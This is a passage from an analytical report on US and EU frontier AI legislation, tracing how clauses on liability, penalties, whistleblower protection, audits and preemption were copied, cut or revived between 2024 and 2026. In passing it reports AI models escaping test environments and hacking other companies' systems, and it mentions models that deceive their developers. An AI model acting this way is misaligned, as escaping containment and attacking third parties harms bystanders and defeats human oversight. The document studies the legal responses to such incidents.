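Other drafters prefer product liability, the law that holds companies liable for defective goods. Senators Durbin and Hawley proposed in September 2025 to treat AI systems as products under federal law, and the Future of Life Institute issued a model product liability bill in July 2026. Courts know product liability well, so it is easier to apply than Weil's punitive damages. In a typical American case, though, a victim has to show that the product was defective, often by pointing to a safer design. That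 may be simple for a chatbot without basic protections for children, but it is difficult for a frontier model whose failure surprised everyone in the industry.

The European Union has taken the same approach further. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. A victim has to prove a defect but not that the manufacturer was careless, and judges can presume a defect in some technically complex cases.

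SB 53 has no liability clause, but ordinary negligence law still applies to AI companies in the United States. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, the start-up in the OpenAI incident would have a direct claim for its losses. Like the Rhode Island bill, the draft protects bystanders, but this gap in existing law is obvious enough that the drafters could have found it separately.

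Liability provisions have fared worse in legislatures than disclosure requirements, in both Brazil and the United States. Developers know roughly what a published report will cost them but cannot limit what a future jury might award.

### From a share of training cost to $1 million

Penalties fell more than any other number in the state laws. SB 1047's final text capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million, so the developer of any covered model could be fined at least $10 million for a first violation.

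| Text | Maximum civil penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced March 2026 |
| SB 53, before the September 2025 amendments | $10 million | Cut by amendment |
| SB 53, enacted | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
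| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency-order rules | Introduced July 2026 |

For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion that spends $1 billion on computation for a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first violation. The European maximum is $300 million. California's is $1 million, or 0.01% of the developer's revenue, and New York's is the same for a first violation. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a penalty of $280 million if the developer defied a federal shutdown order for two weeks.

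New York triples its penalty for repeat violations, which gives its law somewhat more force than California's, but Governor Hochul's amendment cut the original penalties for both first and repeat violations by 90%. Illinois, like New York and California, imposes civil penalties only on large developers.

A low maximum penalty is easier to defend for a disclosure law than for a ban on dangerous releases. A company that publishes a report late has usually done little direct damage, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would also hurt its reputation. California can seek a penalty for each violation, so several violations would cost more. The argument is much weaker for deliberate deception, because a company might accept a $1 million penalty if an honest report would delay a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

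Daily fines work better for continuing violations because the total fine grows until the company complies. The Kill Switch Act would not count a trivial violation or technical defect if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

### Whether cut clauses return after an incident

The shutdown duty failed with SB 1047 in September 2024 and returned in Congress 22 months later. This seems to support the hope a sponsor may have that an accident will bring back a clause they gave up. Some of the earlier text may have survived. Both SB 1047 and the Kill Switch Act use a $100 million test based on the market price of cloud computing, and both require someone to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The federal bill also has the $500 million revenue figure and 15-day reporting period found in SB 53.

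Legislators' own statements are the best evidence that incidents matter. LawAI reports that Representative Lori Trahan attributed her support for the Great American AI Act to the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities. Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act partly by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer also cited recent incidents. Politicians have reasons to present their bills as responses to the news, but Trahan's account is persuasive because she described a change in her own position.

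Lieu and Moran had a text of the Kill Switch Act ready before the OpenAI incident became public. This is evidence against the simplest version of this view, in which a drafter looks for an old clause after an incident. The timing fits a different explanation, that advocates and legislators keep proposing powers and an incident determines which ones get attention. The OpenAI incident also cannot be the only cause, because other conditions changed in 2026. The government had already intervened in releases, several large AI companies were asking for federal rules, and voters had become more concerned about AI.

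An incident can also draw attention to new ideas instead of old ones. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth have no counterpart in SB 1047, while the customer checks for training runs have not returned in any of the main federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare. An escaped model is an obvious argument for an off switch, but support for customer checks might depend on a different event, such as the discovery of a large secret training run.

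No shutdown duty, release permit or special liability rule for frontier models had become American law by early December 2026. The audit clause is the only major provision cut from SB 53 that another state has enacted. The best-documented reason it passed there is that a rewrite satisfied a particular senator. The White House has since pursued outside checks without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

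## Judging whether a model statute shaped the law

Illinois legislators took most of their audit clause from a vetoed California bill, including a phrase about the "empowerment of senior personnel". Most clauses are harder to trace. Two laws may both protect whistleblowers because one legislature copied the other, because one group advised both, or because the idea was already common. Even a clause that was clearly copied may have survived for reasons that have little to do with who wrote it.

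### How to trace a clause

The first step is to collect every dated version of the bill, because the enacted text doesn't show provisions that were added and later removed. SB 53's audit requirement, for instance, is in neither the version the Senate first passed nor the one Newsom signed. The next step is to compare the versions of the relevant clause side by side and note the date of each change.

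Comparing a clause works better than comparing a whole bill. A simple measure splits the earlier clause into overlapping runs of five words and counts how many of them appear in the later text:

Overlap = runs found in the later text / runs in the earlier clause

A 60-word clause has 56 runs of five consecutive words. If 42 of them appear in a later bill, the overlap is 42/56, or 75%. In a 45,000-word bill, the clause would make up only about 0.13% of the text even if legislators had copied every word, so comparing whole bills could easily miss it. Stock legal phrases should be excluded before counting, since two drafters working independently may both write "for purposes of this section".

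The next step is to find out what people were writing about the clause when it changed. Committee analyses and letters are the best sources, but they can be out of date when they appear. The California Legislature's floor analysis of September 2025 prints a letter in which the Secure AI Project and its allies explain SB 53 provision by provision. They describe developers reporting incidents to the attorney general, who could also update the law's definitions. The amendments of 5 September had already removed both provisions, so the letter is evidence about the July text.

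The next step is to find out who asked for the change. A specific request followed by a matching amendment is much better evidence of influence than general support for the bill.

Finally, two texts may be similar because both drew on an earlier source. The 10^26 threshold is the obvious example, since it came from a federal order. The Secure AI Project's letter also traces some required contents of a safety framework to the governor's expert report and others to the Stanford Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose. A later bill that resembles SB 53 on those points may have drawn on the index directly.

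The evidence can be graded roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A long or unusual passage appears in both texts | One text descends from the other, perhaps through a third | Illinois's audit clause and SB 1047 |
| Someone makes a specific request and a matching change follows | That person influenced the clause | Senator Curran's complaint about unqualified auditors |
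| A drafter or sponsor names the source | Borrowing, though the speaker may want to claim or share credit | The Secure AI Project's letter on SB 53 |
| A legislature records a group as a bill's source | The group worked on the bill, but not necessarily on the clause | SB 53's three sponsor organisations |
| Two texts use the same mechanism in different words | Possible borrowing or a shared adviser | Hangzhou's and Zhejiang University's grading of AI risk |
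| Two texts cover the same subject | Almost nothing about descent | China's Article 20 and the scholars' drafts |

Copied wording shows where a clause's text came from, but the law might have included a similar clause even if nobody had supplied the words.

### Protection for people who report dangers

A whistleblower clause stops a company from punishing employees who report dangers, or from silencing them by contract. Such clauses make a good test because legislators kept, narrowed and deleted them in different places:

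| Text | Who was protected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Employees, including contractors and subcontractors | Vetoed with the bill |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Employees and contractors | Narrowed on 5 September 2025 |
| SB 53, enacted | Covered employees | In force |
| RAISE Act | Protections in the initial version, none in the final act | Deleted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Covered employees | Takes effect January 2027 |
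| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Employees and contractors | Not introduced as a whole |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Nobody | Introduced without the clause |

SB 53 clearly drew on SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, and CSIS found that both specified how developers should inform staff of their rights, such as by posting notices at work and giving written notice every year. Two unconnected drafters would be less likely to share such small administrative details than the general idea.

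The expert report's influence on SB 53 is easier to overstate. The bill already protected whistleblowers when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 8 April 2025, ten weeks before the final report. The experts had circulated a draft earlier, which could have influenced the bill, but SB 1047 had a whistleblower clause even before that draft. The experts therefore didn't originate the protection, although SB 53's sponsors wrote that their bill mirrored the experts' advice to protect people who report risks even when no law has been broken. The experts may have widened the protection, which a comparison of the April and July texts could show, and they gave the sponsors a respected source to cite.

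There is much less evidence about who removed the protection for contractors, although the date of the deletion is known. The floor analysis summarizes the Assembly's amendments in one sentence, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and incidents but does not mention this change. Trade groups opposed the bill throughout, but that does not show that they asked for this deletion.

The reason New York deleted whistleblower protection is equally unclear. CSIS calls the deletion a missed opportunity, because researchers consider such protection cheap and effective, but does not report who wanted it removed. Governor Hochul used California's law as a template, but that alone cannot explain the deletion, because California's law included the protection.

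Illinois's clause probably came from California, because New York's final act could not have supplied it and the Illinois bill follows SB 53 closely elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds that both states require notice of employees' rights and an anonymous internal process. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, lists anonymous internal reporting, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for officers and directors, among the ways Illinois went beyond California. Anyone relying only on the law firm's summary would credit Illinois with an idea that California already had. Illinois does let employees use its attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

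### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

State wording then moved into Congress. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, which legislators publish to collect comments before introducing a bill. Its 269 pages covered subjects ranging from AI lessons in schools to notices of AI-related layoffs, and the part on frontier models drew heavily on state wording.

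In *Congress Should Do Something*, an article from the research institute LawAI, Bullock (2026) writes that some of its transparency provisions were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. This is a lawyer's reading, not a measurement of how much of the text overlaps. But the Future of Privacy Forum independently found the same structure, including the states' computation and revenue thresholds and their 30-day deadline for publishing a changed safety framework.

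The federal draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the states set no minimum for their lighter duties. It also dropped the states' requirement that a catastrophe come from a single incident. The draft did not require actual harm for a critical safety incident to be reportable, so a developer might have had to report stolen model weights before anyone was hurt. Dean Ball's draft statute and the July 2025 version of SB 53 both had something close to this rule, but California removed its version in September 2025, so a comparison with SB 53's enacted text alone would make the federal rule look new. The federal draft left out the states' category of models that deceive their developers.

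The audit system would have required large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" every six months to check their compliance and judge whether they were managing catastrophic risk adequately. CSIS links this system to a model recently enacted in Virginia and Connecticut, but that overstates Virginia's law, which only ordered a study. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier versions of the Virginia law would have licensed such bodies. Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verification, later welcomed the federal clause, but that isn't evidence that Fathom wrote it.

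The draft's whistleblower section did not follow SB 53 either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that it covered contractors as well as employees, so it protected more people than California's final law. But according to Bullock, it protected them only when they reported violations of federal law, and existing state laws already provided much of that protection. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger when no law has been broken. California's experts had identified the same gap a year earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the section the draft's best-considered provision because it covered the whole industry, employees couldn't sign their rights away, and it had no expiry date. That praise is compatible with Bullock's criticism, which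 concerns what people could report rather than who could report it.

On 23 July the same two representatives introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), a separate bill that turned one part of the larger draft into legislation (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as developed within the Great American AI Act framework. The bill kept the 10^26 threshold, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

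The draft had a separate section on whistleblowing, but the bill left it out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no avenue to report a violation. That overstates the problem a little, because members of the public, including employees, could report incidents through a confidential channel. But the bill did nothing to stop employers from firing them. The section may have been lost when the draft was split, rather than removed because someone decided employees needed no protection.

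The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. Targeted News Service records that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues report that she was still talking to Obernolte in early December but that he had not formally joined the new bill. There are therefore three separate texts: a broad draft that nobody introduced as a whole, a bipartisan bill still in committee, and Trahan's revision of that bill.

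### How preemption could spread state wording or erase it

If Congress copies a state clause and lets states keep their own laws, the clause spreads. If Congress copies it and overrides the states, its wording spreads, but the state laws it came from lose their force. If Congress overrides the states without copying the clause, the clause disappears. The June draft would have done some of all three.

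The bill would have barred states for three years from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. It would not have affected laws of general application or laws about what happens after deployment. Trahan's office wrote that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call noted that the bill drew no distinction between federalizing those laws and preempting them.

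"Federalized" is a fair description of what would have happened to SB 53's disclosure rules. The same duties would have applied nationally, and the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for them. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms. California cannot realistically demand more, but a federal agency with rulemaking power could. He also argues that Illinois cannot run a complex audit system for companies based elsewhere, and that auditors paid by the companies they audit will compete to be lenient unless someone licenses them.

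Other state clauses had no equivalent in the federal draft. New York and Illinois would have lost their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, since the draft allowed 15 days. The draft also omitted their registers of who owns each large developer. California might also have lost its protection for employees who warn of dangers that break no law, depending on whether a court decided that it regulated "development".

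The clause's reach is hard to predict because the draft defined "development" to include choosing training objectives, changing a model's weights, and deciding whether a model is ready for release. Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots that a company can meet only by retraining its model might count as a rule about development. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of a Texas AI law and California's rule on disclosing training data, and might have reached several states' child-safety laws.

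Bullock considered the frontier part of the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but he thought the draft as a whole would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block state laws not yet written. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly said the draft turned the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. A narrower clause that replaced only the three frontier laws with equivalent federal duties would answer much of this objection, and Bullock would accept it.

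The draft's time limit was less reassuring than it seems, because the federal agency's own powers would also have ended three years after enactment. If Congress failed to renew them, the national system would have lost its regulator at about the time the states got their powers back. States also preempt local governments, as California and Illinois do by barring their cities from regulating frontier AI.

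Opinion in Congress on overriding state AI laws changed quickly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. A year later the FRONTIER Act still displaced SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. By 4 December 2026, none of the three leading frontier proposals, including Trahan's revision, overrode stronger state laws.

### Four explanations of what survives

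CSIS compared six state bills with European, international and company texts and concluded that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The pattern is real, but it rests on only four cases, the veto of California's SB 1047 and three enacted laws. The other two bills had not reached a final outcome. The later laws also copied the earlier ones. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which SB 53 became a benchmark that other states moved towards. If so, the New York and Illinois laws may show only that legislators like a text another state has passed, not that matching existing practice helps a bill survive.

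Whistleblower protection doesn't fit the existing-practice explanation well. Anthropic included it in a transparency framework it offered legislators in 2025, yet New York deleted it and the July FRONTIER Act left it out. Under that explanation, a clause proposed by a leading company should have been among the most likely to survive. Illinois's audits are the opposite exception, because they survived without being existing practice. The explanation also depends on what counts as practice. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism, so the laws may have codified what companies promised more than what they did.

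CSIS attributes the resemblance between texts to the same academics, companies and civil society groups, some with the same funders, working on several texts at once. It rejects the idea that Europe exported its rules. State legislators also coordinated. By September 2026, the sponsors of state frontier laws were issuing joint statements, such as the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), though that one came after all three laws had passed.

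Shared authorship helps explain why a model statute and a law use the same wording, but it doesn't explain well why some proposals are enacted and others aren't. Many of the same people supported SB 1047, which failed, and its successor, which passed. They also wanted audits in both California and Illinois but got them in only one, so something other than their involvement must explain the different outcomes.

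Organised advocacy may matter more than good drafting, as the Center for AI Policy's former director argued. His own organisation is an awkward example, since it had a complete draft and held hundreds of meetings. The fight over preemption is a better example. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and her revised bill left stronger state laws alone. A simpler explanation for the change is that Trahan had accepted preemption, which Obernolte had sought for months, in exchange for a bipartisan bill, and had less reason to accept it once he was no longer formally on the bill. The advertisements may have helped, but their effect cannot be separated from the effects of his absence, a summer of AI incidents and the November elections.

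Drafting can also decide a clause's fate on its own, as it did when new qualifications for auditors won over Senator Curran in Illinois.

Public events explain a bill's timing better than its content. Rep. Lori Trahan said that Mythos had led her to the June draft. When she introduced the FRONTIER Act, a statement from her office mentioned an AI system that had escaped its test environment that week. But the bill's main structure was already in the June draft, seven weeks earlier. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy said in a later release from Trahan's office that the sponsors had used those weeks to close gaps and tighten deadlines, while watching the same news as everyone else. Parshall supports the bill and his account appeared in a sponsor's press release, but it fits the dates. The news also didn't keep the whistleblower section in the bill. That section was dropped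 during the same seven weeks, although an employee is often the first person outside management to know about an escaped model.

The explanations can all be partly true because they explain different things. Shared advisers help explain why the texts look alike, and events help explain why legislators acted in 2026. Existing practice and a successful precedent in another state probably best explain why disclosure duties survived, but neither predicts what happened to every clause.

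### Whether companies wrote the rules

A blunter version of the existing-practice explanation is that the companies in effect wrote the laws that bind them. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's 2025 framework, published while several state bills were under discussion, was explicitly a proposal for legislators, and the enacted laws require much of what it contained. Companies also lobbied against stronger bills, and the clauses they disliked most are largely missing from the enacted laws.

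Anthropic went further in 2026, circulating a draft federal bill. By Hashim's account, the bill let auditors certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court. The court would not have deferred to the department's judgement, and would have weighed the harm an order might do to the developer. The draft would also have overridden state frontier laws and prevented state legislatures or courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsor organisations, objected that the court did not have to consider the harm of leaving a model available. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough".

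A company can be said to have written a law only if its proposal was enacted. None of the three leading bills of December followed Anthropic's draft on preemption, and all of them would let the government block a dangerous model. The leading developers had also split over SB 53, so they did not all want the same thing. Anthropic's 2025 framework surprised CSIS by omitting any duty to protect model weights from theft. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure their weights, so that requirement did not come from Anthropic's framework.

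The resemblance in other places is poor evidence of authorship. SB 1047 required written safety protocols in 2024, before Anthropic offered its 2025 framework, and companies had already promised similar documents at Seoul. Legislators, companies and experts were copying one another. A fairer charge is that companies strongly influenced what could pass. They made some duties look ordinary by adopting them, and their opposition to others made those politically risky for a governor to sign. That influence would leave little trace in the wording, because a company that gets a clause deleted leaves no text to compare.

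### What evidence would separate the explanations

The comparison by Pham and colleagues is the best existing study of text reuse in this field, but it cannot settle these questions because it left out superseded versions and used no frontier safety draft as a model. A better study would include every dated version, the model statutes from the Center for AI Policy and Ball, Anthropic's proposals, the European code and the expert report. It would compare single clauses, discount stock phrases, and record deletions as well as matches. This would show who borrowed from whom much more reliably than a lawyer's impression that a passage is almost verbatim, though it would do little to explain why a clause survived.

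To test whether existing practice decides which clauses survive, someone would need to list which of a bill's clauses each company already followed before the bill was introduced, including clauses that legislators later cut. If it does, more companies should have been following the surviving clauses than the cut ones. A list drawn up after the law passes is likely to be biased, because a duty that became law is easy to describe as normal.

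Researchers could test the role of shared experts and advocates by tracing who requested each provision or change. Marked-up drafts, emails released under public records laws, and interviews with committee staff could show whether a group supplied a clause, defended it, or only endorsed it. The removal of contractors from SB 53 would be a good place to start, because the change was small, its date is known, and only a few people could have requested it.

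Drafts finished before an event became news make it easier to test how much the event shaped a bill. The drafting stamp on the Kill Switch Act allowed this test for the OpenAI incident, and dated drafts of other bills could allow it for the Mythos announcement.

Two pending state bills will also provide evidence. The Massachusetts bill already follows California's SB 53, while Michigan's includes outside audits and a spending test. If legislators in other states now treat SB 53 as a benchmark, Michigan's are likely to drop both provisions before passage. If they keep the audits despite the companies' objections, neither existing practice nor SB 53's influence will explain the result.
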